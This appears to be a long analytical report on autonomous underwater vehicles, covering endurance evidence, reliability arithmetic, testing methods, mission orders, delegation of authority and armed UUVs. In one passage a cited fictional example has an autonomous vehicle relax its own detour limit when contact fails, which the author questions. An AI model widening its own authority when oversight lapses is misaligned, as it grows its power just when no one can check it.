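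CAMP should produce better evidence, since Anduril must carry out a long, "operationally representative" demonstration within four months of the contract award. According to Fletcher, the Pentagon asked for a vehicle that can manoeuvre without satellite navigation, dive below 200 m, stay underwater for long periods, place payloads on the seabed and be shipped by commercial freight (Breaking Defense's *DIU, Navy tap Anduril to prototype Dive-XL autonomous submarine*). None of these requirements covers how the vehicle should respond to a fault or an unexpected ship.

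The Autosub Long Range's 2022 voyage, by contrast, has a detailed public record that includes its failures. In August 2024, two vehicles of the same family crossed from Iceland to the Outer Hebrides, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *What Makes Autosub Long Range Unique?*. BBC News' *Down into the ocean's 'twilight zone' with Boaty McBoatface* puts the distance at more than 2,000 km, the longest journey yet for this class of vehicle. The table still uses the 2022 voyage because its interventions are public.

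| | Envoy | HUGIN Endurance | Dive-XL | Autosub Long Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 385 hours | "Multi-week"; hours not disclosed | 100 hours | 34 days |
| Distance | 2,023 km | 2,220 km | Not disclosed | About 2,000 km |
| Contact with operators | Not disclosed | None after 10 hours | Not disclosed | By satellite, about once a day |
| Navigation aids | Not disclosed | One transponder, last used at 10 hours | Not disclosed | Satellite fixes at the surface |
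| Human interventions | Not disclosed | None after 10 hours | Not disclosed | Several, including a reboot and new routes |
| Position error | Not disclosed | About 0.02% of distance, on return | Not disclosed | Typically under 2% of distance between fixes, on early coastal legs |
| Who reported it | Maker | Maker | Maker | Builders and operators, in a journal |

HUGIN Endurance comes closest to the hypothetical 30-day mission because it covered a similar distance without contact. Its maker hasn't disclosed exactly how long it was at sea. The Autosub went at most about 55 hours between instructions, on the leg where a bad compass calibration sent it the wrong way.

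### Orca's delays

Boeing's Orca shows that a programme's troubles may reveal little about autonomy. According to O'Connor, a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the delay at about five years. The US Navy received a first test vehicle in 2023 and planned to use what it learned on five more. In December 2024, the first of those five was complete and due for delivery early the next year, according to Breaking Defense.

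A vehicle can be late because its hull is hard to build, its batteries fail their tests or its software makes poor choices. Only the last would be evidence about decision-making. O'Connor mentions "repeated setbacks" without saying which of these caused them, so the five years can't fairly count against Orca's autonomy. Chris Brose, strategy chief at Anduril, a competitor, also grouped the problems together when he told Breaking Defense that the industry had struggled to build affordable vehicles that can perform missions autonomously and survive the deep sea.

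Manufacturing problems still indirectly limit what anyone can know about the software, because a vehicle in a factory logs no hours at sea. One Orca that spent a total of one year at sea during those five years would have accumulated nearly 8,800 hours, more than Anduril reports for its whole fleet.

### How many hours would be enough

Suppose mission-ending failures occur at a constant rate λ, as in the reliability formula for faults. The chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

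e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/T per hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure would be less than 1 in 20.

For a 90% chance of completing a 720-hour mission, e^(−720λ) has to be 0.9, which makes λ about 0.000146 per hour, or one failure in 6,800 hours. Setting 3/T equal to this rate gives a T of about 20,500 hours. The vehicle would need to spend 2.3 years at sea without a mission-ending failure, or more than 28 month-long missions in a row.

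Each failure increases the number of hours needed to support the same claim. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five. With one failure, the team would need about 32,400 hours.

The table applies this to the public records. The last column gives the lowest chance of completing 720 hours that is consistent with each record at the 95% level.

| Record | Hours | Failures assumed | Upper bound on failures per 1,000 hours | Lowest chance of completing 720 hours |
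|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy's voyage | 385 | 0 | 7.8 | 0.4% |
| Autosub's 2022 voyage, without help | 818 | 2 | 7.7 | 0.4% |
| Anduril's whole fleet | 6,752 | 0 | 0.44 | 73% |
| Anduril's whole fleet | 6,752 | 5 | 1.6 | 33% |
| Required record | 20,500 | 0 | 0.15 | 90% |

These figures are limits, not estimates. Envoy's reliability is probably far higher than 0.4%, but a single 16-day voyage can't rule out that the vehicle would nearly always fail within 30 days.

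How much Anduril's figures prove depends heavily on details the company hasn't disclosed. In a press release in Naval News, it reports a total of 6,752 hours and 42,355 km for all its undersea vehicles and presents this as proof of reliability. The release doesn't mention failures, the total combines different models, and the individual voyages may have been short. A thousand dives of six or seven hours would reach the same number of hours but provide no evidence about marine growth or wear in the fourth week of a voyage.

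The Autosub's two assumed failures are the bad compass calibration and the false seabed readings. It completed its voyage because people dealt with both, so its record with daily contact has no mission-ending failures. Without contact, either could have ended the mission. This is a judgement, since staff ordered the calibration and a vehicle on its own might never have attempted one. But the case shows that a failure rate measured with people in contact can't simply be applied to a mission without them.

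Publicity also distorts the record, because companies can announce their successes and leave out their failures. If a vehicle has a 30% chance of completing a long voyage, a company that makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A voyage is stronger evidence if the company announces it beforehand, as Anduril did with its 1,000-mile plan, and then publishes the result whether or not the vehicle succeeds.

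A fleet can collect hours faster. Ten vehicles at sea half the time would reach 20,500 hours in under six months, but if they all run the same software in the same bay, they will mostly repeat one another's tests. Software updates are another difficulty, because the earlier hours were logged with a program the vehicle no longer runs. Discarding them all after every small correction would be excessive, but a new planner or navigation filter would justify restarting much of the count.

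### Why endurance is not judgement

Even 20,500 hours without a failure wouldn't show that a vehicle makes good decisions. A vehicle could complete them by following a fixed script in calm water. One that would ignore a failing battery could also complete them, provided the battery never failed. Envoy's 4,000 manoeuvres could all have been planned before it dived. The voyage best supports the validation of the fuel cell, which is how the power system's maker presents it in its announcement (Infinity Fuel Cell and Hydrogen, 2026).

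Good judgement can also make an endurance record worse. A vehicle that correctly turns back when it meets a strong current will cover less distance than one that continues and gets home by luck.

When a decision is rare, the number of times a vehicle has faced it matters more than the number of hours it has run. Suppose a vehicle has to deal with a fishing boat near its surfacing point once every 1,000 hours. In 20,500 hours, it would do so about 20 times. Even if it chose well every time, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 encounters without a mistake, or 34 years at sea. Waiting that long is impractical, so testers have to create these encounters.

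### What a test of decisions would vary

None of the accounts of the four voyages describes a deliberate attempt to mislead or disable the vehicle, but a test of the vehicle's decisions would consist mostly of such attempts. The examples below use problems from earlier sections.

| What changes | How testers could do it | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Load a forecast that understates a head-on current | Drop survey lines early enough to get home with the reserve |
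| Fault | Restrict a rudder, or raise the electrical load partway through | Continue if the vehicle can still steer and has enough energy, otherwise turn back |
| False data | Store a beacon's position 2.5 km from its true one | Notice the conflict with dead reckoning and allow for a larger error |
| Unexpected vessel | Station a boat over the planned surfacing point | Wait, or surface somewhere else |

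Testers should write down the acceptable responses before each run. Otherwise they may approve a response just because the vehicle returned. They should also judge each decision by the information the vehicle could have had at the time, because the outcome may not show whether the decision was sensible.

Some runs should contain no disturbance, or one too small to matter. A vehicle that surfaces at every odd reading would pass every test that involves real danger, but it would be useless for a month-long mission and unsafe wherever the surface is dangerous.

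Combinations matter because one problem can be mistaken for another, as when a Doppler log that reads too low looks like a head-on current. Four disturbances at three levels each give 81 combinations. Showing a 90% success rate in one combination takes 29 runs without a failure, so all 81 would take 2,349. That is too many to run at sea, so a team would have to choose the combinations that matter most.

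### Simulation

A simulator can make thousands of runs cheaply, and the Autosub's operators used one before the 2022 voyage. Phillips and colleagues describe it as a physics-based simulator that connects to the vehicle's own control software and runs at four times real time, so a 12-hour mission takes three hours. The team simulated the 43 most complex planned missions. The runs exposed incorrect time limits in the mission scripts and confirmed that the vehicle would follow the intended path on complicated dives. A separate six-week test ran the software on real hardware ashore to check its stability.

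Neither of the two major failures at sea had appeared in these tests. The compass problem began when the operators gave the vehicle too little time to reach the calibration waypoint, the same sort of mistake that simulation had revealed elsewhere. After the calibration failed, a software bug applied bad values to the compass. A simulated calibration would have revealed the bug only if someone had deliberately made it fail. The false seabed readings would have been harder to reproduce, because the simulator would have needed a realistic model of how the sonar responds to plankton or other particles in deep water.

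One computer running at four times real time could simulate 20,500 hours in seven months, and 100 computers could do it in about two days. But the 3/T bound would then apply to the simulated vehicle in the simulated sea. How well it applies to the real vehicle depends on the simulator's accuracy, which only sea trials can measure. The North Sea gliders, for example, surfaced on average 1.1 to 1.6 km from where their simulator had predicted.

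Simulation is more useful for finding bad decisions than for proving that there are none. A team could run all 81 combinations many times, find those in which the planner does worst, and test those at sea. If the real vehicle behaves as the simulated one did, the team has some reason to believe the other simulation results.

Some companies also want to use simulation during a mission. According to Marine Technology News, Cellula has signed a memorandum of understanding with Integer Technologies, whose software combines forecasts with a "digital twin", a simulation updated with live sensor data. Integer designed the operator software for people ashore. A twin ashore would get no new data while the vehicle is out of contact, so it would gradually become an ordinary forecast.

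### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program, or a model of one, has a stated property in every case the model allows. A proof can cover an unlimited number of runs, which is impossible when testing them one at a time.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) applies formal proof to an underwater maintenance and repair vehicle, which might hit a pipeline or other structure because of an operator or software error. A component called the Last Response Engine monitors the system and enforces safety limits. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, the researchers proved that a model of this engine is free of deadlock, meaning it can never reach a state where no further step is possible. Once the model and proof method are in place, the proof takes two short commands. It serves as one piece of evidence in an assurance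 case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

Deadlock would be a serious fault in a safety program, because the program could freeze as the vehicle approached a pipeline. But proving that an engine is free of deadlock shows little about its safety, since an engine that always ordered full speed ahead would be too. A more useful proof would show that whenever the measured distance to a structure falls below a limit, the engine orders the vehicle to stop within a set time.

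Even that proof would assume that the vehicle's measurements are correct. The Autosub's safety stop, which brought the vehicle up when the seabed seemed too close, worked as designed at the edge of the continental shelf, but it was acting on false readings. A formal check of the stop would presumably have found nothing wrong. Formal verification also applies to a model, so someone has to show that the code on the vehicle matches it. The case study concerns the model and isn't evidence of how the engine performs at sea.

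### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, well-tested program that overrides complex software when a set limit is about to be broken. The Autosub's safety stop, for example, brought the vehicle up whatever the mission plan required. The monitor doesn't have to diagnose the planner's fault, so people can use one with software too complicated to verify.

*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) takes this idea further for robots that have to keep revisiting places. Its monitor checks the robot's behaviour without examining the software that controls it. The researchers tried it on a mobile robot in a laboratory labyrinth. Under water, such a monitor would usually have to rely on the vehicle's own position estimate. If terrain matching had placed the vehicle in the wrong valley, the monitor would check its progress through that valley and might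 detect no error.

Shared sensors limit how much protection a monitor can add. Suppose the planner would break a limit once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of these cases. If the two fail independently, the vehicle breaks the limit once in 100,000 hours. If instead one in ten planner errors comes from a faulty sensor that also misleads the monitor, the vehicle breaks the limit about once in 9,200 hours. Improving the monitor's program would then hardly help, and giving the monitor a separate sensor would help much more.

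A monitor can also make things worse. After false readings repeatedly triggered the safety stop, the staff had to drive the Autosub about 10 km along the surface, exposed to the waves, to reach shallower water. They couldn't tell what was causing the readings because the satellite link carried only a thinned-out version of the data. After the voyage, the team filtered the raw sonar data more heavily and decided to let operators set a distance within which the vehicle ignores echoes. Ignoring nearby echoes should reduce false alarms, but the vehicle could miss a real obstacle if operators set the distance badly.

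### Extending missions in stages

The remaining approach is to build up hours at sea in an order that limits the harm from early failures. Autosub3 did this by running supervised kilometres before going under the ice, and the Autosub Long Range team followed a longer sequence. Their vehicle completed 39 missions in Loch Ness, where its trials ended with ten days of continuous running. Off Plymouth, a research vessel stood by for the first dives and compared its own temperature measurements with the vehicle's before the vehicle set out alone.

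Phillips and colleagues also planned for recovery during the voyage, and identified boats that could collect the vehicle from up to 60 nautical miles offshore. Only large ocean-going ships could reach it farther out, so the team timed the voyage to coincide with a research ship's work in the same area. The vehicle first dived to 1,000 m about two weeks into the voyage, after a dive to about 650 m. The 1,000 m dive was still a large step from Loch Ness, where the water depth had limited the trials to 220 m, and the centre normally tests a new vehicle's depth rating with a ship nearby.

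A good argument for staging trials is that it exposed both major failures while people could still correct them. It worked because the later stages differed from the earlier ones. A hundred more days in Loch Ness would not have exposed a vehicle to the spring bloom at the edge of the shelf. Each new sea area, season or depth can bring failures that the earlier stages could not have revealed.

Lengthening the time between contacts is also slow. A team might start at two days and double the interval after each successful stage, reaching 32 days at the fifth. Three runs per stage would take 186 days at sea in total, but three successes are consistent with a vehicle that fails 63% of the time. Showing 90% reliability at every stage requires 29 runs per stage, which would take almost five years.

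A team can learn more from each trial by letting the vehicle make its own decisions while people watch. In a 30-day trial, the vehicle could surface every day and record a satellite fix without using it to navigate. Staff would compare each fix with the vehicle's own position estimate and take over only if the vehicle were in danger. They could also note each decision they would have made differently. This would test navigation and planning at much less risk than sending the vehicle out of reach, but the daily surfacing makes it a poor rehearsal for a mission that stays at depth or under ice.

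## Authority given in advance

A vehicle's owners use its mission orders to set what it may decide when they can't reach it. Trials measure how well the vehicle performs, but they don't settle how much it should be allowed to decide. The orders fix its goals, area, depth and duration, what it may and may not do, and how it responds if an expected message never comes. A list of waypoints leaves the vehicle almost nothing to decide, while an order to survey an area and return by day 30 lets it choose its speed and which survey lines to drop.

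Armed forces have long given people orders of this second, looser kind, a practice called mission command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a leader who states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. They propose that militaries treat machines the same way, and call this "meaningful human command". People debating military robots usually demand "meaningful human control" instead, which Hepworth and colleagues define as direct oversight by an operator with the time and information to step in. They think this loses most of the benefit of autonomy.

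*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) used the same phrase earlier for something closer to a contract. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would serve the same purpose for a machine out of contact. It would describe the machine's weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions its commander has authorised, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which behaviour.

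Devitt suggests that commanders rehearse slow undersea missions in a sped-up simulation, since nobody stays attentive through weeks of uneventful travel. The Autosub's simulator runs at four times real time. At that speed, a 30-day mission would still take more than a week to rehearse, so the rehearsal would have to skip from one decision to the next.

### Orders for the 30-day mission

Suppose the operators of the 30-day mission described earlier, which had no scheduled messages, now add one. The last 200 km of the 600 km of survey lines cross a fishing ground, and nobody will know whether boats are working there until the vehicle arrives. The operators therefore moor a relay buoy at the edge of the survey area to pass on a short coded message by sound.

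| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Goal | Bring back the data. Survey as many of the 600 km of lines as possible, in the listed order. |
| Area | Stay within 15 km of the planned route, after allowing for three standard deviations of position error. |
| Depth | Stay between 100 m and 1,000 m deep, and at least 50 m above the seabed. |
| Time | Leave the survey area within 19.5 days of departure. Reach the recovery point at the end of day 30. |
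| Allowed without asking | Change speed, restart equipment, go round obstacles, drop lines, turn back. |
| Forbidden | Approach or follow a vessel, touch anything on the seabed, or surface before day 30 unless the vehicle would otherwise sink. |
| Contact | On arrival, listen at the relay for "survey all" or "return". |
| Lost contact | Listen for 12 hours at two depths. Then survey only the first 400 km and go home. |

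These limits leave the vehicle less room for detours when its position is more uncertain. It can stray 12 km from the planned route before it reaches the area limit if its position has a standard deviation of 1 km, but only about 3 km if the standard deviation is 3.9 km.

### A missed contact

The vehicle reaches the relay buoy's expected position halfway through day 11 and detects no signal. The buoy may have failed, a layer of water may be bending the sound away, someone may be jamming the signal, or the vehicle may be in the wrong place.

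Hearing nothing makes it much more likely that the vehicle has drifted out of the relay's range. Suppose the chance of that was 10% beforehand, and that within range the vehicle would hear the message nine times out of ten. The chance of hearing nothing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. Given that it has heard nothing, the chance that it is out of range is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. So the orders should also make it check its position, perhaps by comparing soundings with its map, before it starts the survey. Otherwise it might run the supposedly safe 400 km of lines across the fishing ground.

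Circling for 12 hours at 0.77 m/s uses about 0.7 kWh, as much as 33 km of travel. The vehicle then surveys for six days and leaves on day 17, two and a half days early. Going home at its usual speed and waiting there would use 18.8 kWh, while slowing to 0.62 m/s to arrive on time would use 15.8 kWh.

The operators don't know any of this, because the relay can't confirm whether the vehicle received its message. The fixed arrival time solves that problem, since the recovery ship comes on day 30 whatever happened.

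A simpler lost-contact rule would have done worse. "Continue as planned" would have sent the vehicle among the fishing boats, and "go home" would have given up 400 km of lines that needed no confirmation.

The orders should also name who may send the message. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of command for uncrewed surface vessels, after the US Navy first sent one to sea with a carrier strike group in October 2026. If the only ship with the right encryption key sinks, nobody else can recall the vehicle. A second headquarters with its own key would help, if the vehicle's orders list it before departure.

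### Does lack of supervision justify delegation?

Defense News' *US Navy* (2013) gave a common argument for autonomy in brief: people often can't communicate with underwater vehicles, so the vehicles have to operate on their own. In the same report Card, then the US director of naval intelligence, warned of "legal implications", especially if the vehicles carried weapons. Spelled out, the argument is:

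1. People can't supervise a vehicle that is out of contact.
2. Some of its decisions can't wait until contact resumes.
3. Therefore people must give it authority over those decisions.

The claim about supervision is close to literally true under an ice shelf. In open water, supervision is more often possible but has drawbacks. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that physics limits how far, how fast and how much people can communicate with a UUV. Short messages are still possible within those limits. Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*, imagines an extra-large vehicle that detects a submarine and, to stay hidden, releases a small vehicle to carry its report to the surface. Cellula and the small-vehicle maker ecoSUB demonstrated this kind of release from Envoy in 2022. The National Research Council had already suggested sending up a small module on a tether.

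Navies may avoid even this to keep a vehicle hidden, and Sparrow and Lucas (2016) conclude in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* that an effective uncrewed submersible must be able to operate autonomously. But an owner who prefers not to supervise a vehicle is in a different position from one who can't.

The lack of contact can also be a design choice. The UK government's *Competition document* asked for a vehicle that could operate independently for at least three months, up to 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 km) from its launch point. A navy that orders a vehicle designed to work without contact can't then treat the lack of contact as a natural limit that forces it to delegate decisions.

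Only some decisions can wait. Chen and colleagues base their argument on faults, where a vehicle can't defer to a remote operator, and they are clearly right about a leak or a jammed rudder. But many decisions that look urgent are about opportunities the vehicle can pass up. If an unidentified vessel appears, the vehicle can usually turn away and lose only the chance to find out more.

Even if both premises hold for some decision, the conclusion follows only if the mission is also worth doing in its present form and a choice by the vehicle is better than a harmless default. I would expect a defender of delegation to argue for both of these steps, but the short version of the argument omits them.

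### Ways to delegate less

The owner can refuse the mission, though this may shift the danger to someone else. In HII's *Autonomous Undersea Warfare Is Here*, Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, then commander of US submarine forces, said that UUVs could take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" tasks and free submarines for other work. Refusing is hard to defend if it means sending a crew into a minefield instead, but it does little harm if a ship could do the same survey next spring.

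Narrowing the mission keeps most of its value, and the example orders do so by making part of the survey depend on a message. People can also limit what a particular program may do. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) proposes putting language models on board as supervisors with no authority over the controls. They would explain what the vehicle is doing and help choose which information to send over a slow link. The existing safety checks and mission limits would still apply to any action. This conservative proposal would reduce the need for delegation by making better use of the contact that exists.

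Five trips to the surface for scheduled contact would add about 2% to the energy the mission needs, so the main drawback is the risk of collision or discovery.

Sparrow and Lucas discuss an argument that an owner should accept a lot of that risk, at least before an attack. The law of war requires combatants to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to them. A UUV has no crew to endanger, so its owner could be required to have it use active sonar, surface, or wait for a person's authorisation. Taken to its conclusion, the argument makes fully autonomous operation unethical. Sparrow and Lucas reply that the loss of the vehicle itself may count, and that friendly forces may depend on it. The second reply seems much better, but it works only when somebody is depending on the vehicle.

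Inaction can be the default when nothing in the orders fits. In *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) wrote orders for drones that help find a sailor who has fallen off a ship. After any unexpected problem, the drones must halt and await further orders. That makes sense near a ship whose crew can take over. A UUV that halts may float up or drift with the current, so its operators have to define inaction. For most of the 30-day mission, it could mean heading home at working depth and starting nothing new.

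Hepworth and colleagues favour more initiative. In their fictional example, a ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time, and to include a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to send, so it sets off anyway, and the commander approves when the message finally arrives. Hepworth and colleagues would expect the same of a human subordinate.

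The vehicle's decision is easy to accept in this example, because delay could kill the soldier and the detour harms nobody. But letting a vehicle relax its own limit because contact has failed worries me as a general rule, more than it seems to worry them, because its authority grows just when nobody can check it. The commander could have had the same result by adding one line to the orders, allowing a 10% detour if no message gets through, and then a person would have chosen the wider limit.

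### The comparison with submarine captains

Crewed submarines also spend long periods out of contact, and navies trust their captains to act without asking. Mission command has always been routine in the submarine service, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. It gives the example of Stoker, a First World War submarine commander who was instructed to "run amok" and had to judge how best to do so while weighing the risks to his boat and crew.

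Some of this practice carries over easily, including assigned areas, reporting times and clear statements of who may change them. In a fictional mission from the Naval Submarine League, a large UUV keeps covert watch at the entrance to a port. When it needs more room, a task-force commander, rather than the vehicle itself, extends its assigned water, using authority that another commander delegated beforehand.

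The reason for trusting captains applies less well to UUVs. The Australian Army Research Centre explains that better radio at first changed little in naval command, partly because commanders ashore still didn't understand the situation better than the commander at sea. So captains had authority both because they were hard to reach and because they knew more. A UUV has newer information than its operators, but it may understand it much less well than they would. It might detect a nearby engine but be unable to tell whether it belongs to a trawler or a patrol boat, or whether the crew is in trouble.

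A captain can also recognise a case that nobody foresaw. Devitt notes that a machine can't change its mind about its directive or depart from the actions people have authorised, and sees this as one reason planning ahead may work better for machines than for patients. This makes the vehicle more predictable, but it also means nobody on board can notice that the orders were written for a different situation.

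Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bunker, ask which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Mutual trust can't, because a vehicle can't return a commander's confidence. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative apply only in some contexts. They think accepting risk suits machines well because machines can quantify it. That is doubtful for a UUV, which has too little information about the risk of discovery even to decide when to surface.

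Even people find a commander's intent hard to understand. The US Navy captain Shafley complains in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent* that statements of intent in naval operations are seldom understandable, let alone usable, because staffs fill them with jargon. Virgadamo, another US naval officer, argues in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command* (2019) that the service lacks a vocabulary of standard tasks, so its orders become long and imprecise. An experienced officer can often guess the purpose of a vague order, but an automated planner needs a goal it can score, which an order like "run amok" doesn't provide.

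Devitt therefore expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people and to spell out many more options. But Devitt recalls that at the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Vehicles may need the same type of orders that has served human commanders badly in changing conditions. Simple missions avoid most of this difficulty, which is another reason to narrow them.

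Personal accountability doesn't carry over from a captain to a UUV. A captain can explain a decision, be punished for it, and die if it was a bad one. For a UUV, responsibility has to rest with people ashore. Hepworth and colleagues would place it with the military unit as a whole, and say that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That is true, but if the chain is long, each person's share of the responsibility can be small enough to dismiss.

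Devitt asks more of the commander who signs the directive. The commander must know the vehicle well, be free from pressure, and have all the relevant facts. A commander who approved a month-long mission based on a manufacturer's total of hours at sea, without a list of failures, would hardly meet this standard.

### Sorting decisions

Operators could sort decisions by how reversible they are, how much time there is, how good the vehicle's information is, and how much harm a mistake could do to others. When the vehicle could stop and ask, a rough test for delegating a decision is:

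(e_v − e_p) · H < D

Here e_v is the chance that the vehicle chooses wrongly, e_p is the chance that people would choose wrongly after reading its report, H is the harm from a wrong choice, and D is the loss from asking. Good onboard information lowers e_v, reversibility lowers H, and urgency raises D. If no answer can arrive, the alternative to acting is the default, so the test becomes e_v · H < D, where D is now the loss from following the default.

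This test would let an owner weigh danger to a fishing crew against lost survey time. Harm to others therefore needs a separate limit that applies regardless of what the owner would save.

| Decision | Reversible? | Time available | Onboard information | Harm to others | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Yes, at a cost in energy | Minutes to hours | Good if the position estimate is sound | Low inside the set area | Vehicle |
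| Aborted task | While the vehicle is still nearby | Usually hours | Good on energy, mixed on faults | Usually low | Vehicle, which records what it skipped |
| Approach to an unknown vessel | No, once it causes alarm or a collision | The vehicle can usually stay away | Poor | Possibly serious | People, for each case |
| Scuttling | No | Possibly minutes | Poor | Danger to anyone alongside, pollution | People, or a very narrow preset rule |

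**A detour** is the easiest case. Suppose a wrong choice during the survey would waste 12 hours, and the vehicle chooses wrongly 10% of the time while people do so 2% of the time. Asking people would save about an hour on average, but surfacing from 1,000 m and returning takes 2.8 hours. The vehicle should therefore decide for itself, as long as it stays inside its area.

A vehicle has better data on its own battery than anyone ashore, and the loss from an aborted task falls mostly on the owner. The exception is a task that others rely on. If a vehicle looking for mines skips 20 km of survey lines and its map doesn't show the gap, a ship may later sail through the unsearched area.

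**An approach to an unknown vessel** should wait for a person's permission, because staying away normally does little harm. Rescue is an awkward exception. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat should reveal itself in order to help, and whether its commander is accountable for a failure to help. Sparrow and Lucas note that seafarers have a strong duty to rescue people lost at sea, and suggest that large uncrewed craft could carry inflatable rafts or emergency beacons. A flat ban on approaching vessels would rule out such help, so whoever writes the ban has to decide whether to make an exception for rescue.

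**Scuttling** is poorly suited to delegation in every respect except that there may be no time to ask an operator. A vehicle on the surface can't easily tell capture from rescue. The research yacht that picked up the drifting glider Redwing would have found nothing if the glider had been programmed to sink when strangers approached. Erasing data and encryption keys protects much of what a navy wants to protect, with far less danger to anyone alongside. A preset scuttling rule might be defensible for a vehicle that is already sinking in deep water, because little remains to decide.

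### Orders that go out of date

Orders reflect what people knew on the day the vehicle left. Suppose a vehicle leaves with orders to follow an enemy's warships, and the two sides agree a ceasefire on day four. If no message can reach the vehicle, it may keep following the ships for another 26 days. The other navy could reasonably consider this a breach of the ceasefire, and the vehicle's own side would have no way to stop it.

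The same problem arises when a single ship's status changes. Sparrow and Lucas consider a ship that surrenders after a crewed submarine has fired a torpedo at it. They call its destruction a tragedy but not a crime, since nobody could have known it would surrender. They doubt that this excuse would cover an autonomous weapon that attacks days, rather than hours, after launch. Anyone who sends a vehicle out for a month can foresee that circumstances will change, even without knowing how.

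If relevant changes happen at a constant rate of 0.02 a day, the chance that the orders are out of date after t days is:

1 − e^(−0.02t)

That gives 18% after 10 days and 45% after 30. In practice the rate varies greatly between orders. The shape of the seabed will hardly change in a month, but boats can fill an empty fishing ground overnight, and a ship can surrender in minutes.

Advance instructions have a discouraging record in medicine. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. Devitt responds that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for. That helps, but a relative or doctor at a patient's bedside can see when things have turned out differently from what the directive assumed, and nobody can do this for a vehicle out of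 contact.

An *expiry time* ends a permission at a set hour unless a new message renews it. The vehicle needs only a clock to apply the limit, and a jammer can't extend the permission. At the same rate of change, a vehicle that never gets new orders would on average spend about 25% of a 30-day mission acting on outdated ones. With renewals every five days, that falls to about 5%. But an outdated permission stays in force until it expires. If the permission to follow warships lasts three days and the ceasefire begins an hour after a renewal, the vehicle can still follow them for 71 hours.

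A *required confirmation* is stricter. The vehicle may not act until it receives a fresh message about that particular act, so its orders can go out of date only between the message and the act, but anyone who can jam the link can prevent the act. Requiring confirmation is tolerable for approaching a vessel, where doing nothing is usually safe, but it would make no sense for avoiding a collision.

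A covert vehicle could combine the two without transmitting. A shore station might broadcast a short coded "orders still valid" message once a day on very low frequency radio, and stop when a ceasefire begins. The vehicle would rise near the surface to listen, and its more sensitive permissions would lapse after three missed broadcasts in a row. If each broadcast has an independent 90% chance of getting through, the chance of missing any given three in a row is one in a thousand. A broken antenna would make every broadcast fail, however, and the vehicle would then lose those permissions unnecessarily. When permissions affect other people, this is better than keeping them after they should have ended.

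Some permissions, such as those to steer, avoid ships and go home, should never expire. If they expired at midnight on day 30, a vehicle running late would be drifting on day 31, possibly in the path of the ship sent to collect it.

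## Weapons on vehicles out of contact

Permission to attack is the most serious authority a navy could give a vehicle before it leaves. Operators could limit that permission by area, time or a required message, as with other permissions, but nobody can reverse a mistaken attack, and one torpedo can kill an entire crew. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A UUV that chose a target and fired a torpedo at it while out of contact would fit that definition.

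### The torpedo fired from Excalibur

On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's extra-large UUV Excalibur fired an American Mk 48 torpedo during a trial at a test range in Scotland. Excalibur is 12 m long and displaces 19 tonnes. Crewed submarines use the Mk 48 against ships and other submarines. The trial was part of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US.

The British government called the torpedo launch reported in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) a live firing, and said it was the first time Britain or the United States had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The US Navy specified that the weapon was an exercise torpedo, which normally carries recording equipment instead of a warhead. "Live" therefore presumably means only that the torpedo actually left the vehicle.

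According to the US Navy, the work focused on proving that the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the torpedo and the vehicle worked, since neither was designed for the other. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes the result in the same terms. It doesn't mention a target, or disclose who or what would have chosen one or who ordered the launch.

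A person could well have given the order to fire, since a year earlier the Royal Navy (2025) had reported communicating from Australia with Excalibur while the vehicle was submerged in British waters. Command and control is also part of the next phase, Project CUTLASS, which will use Anduril's Dive-XL. The firing is good evidence that a navy can arm a large UUV, but it doesn't show that the vehicle can judge when to fire.

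### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for American weapons but does not bind the Royal Navy. The British government said in 2022 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons and promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets.

The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The standard does not require an operator to control the weapon throughout. A commander could therefore argue that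 all the necessary judgement was exercised in writing the orders before the vehicle left port.

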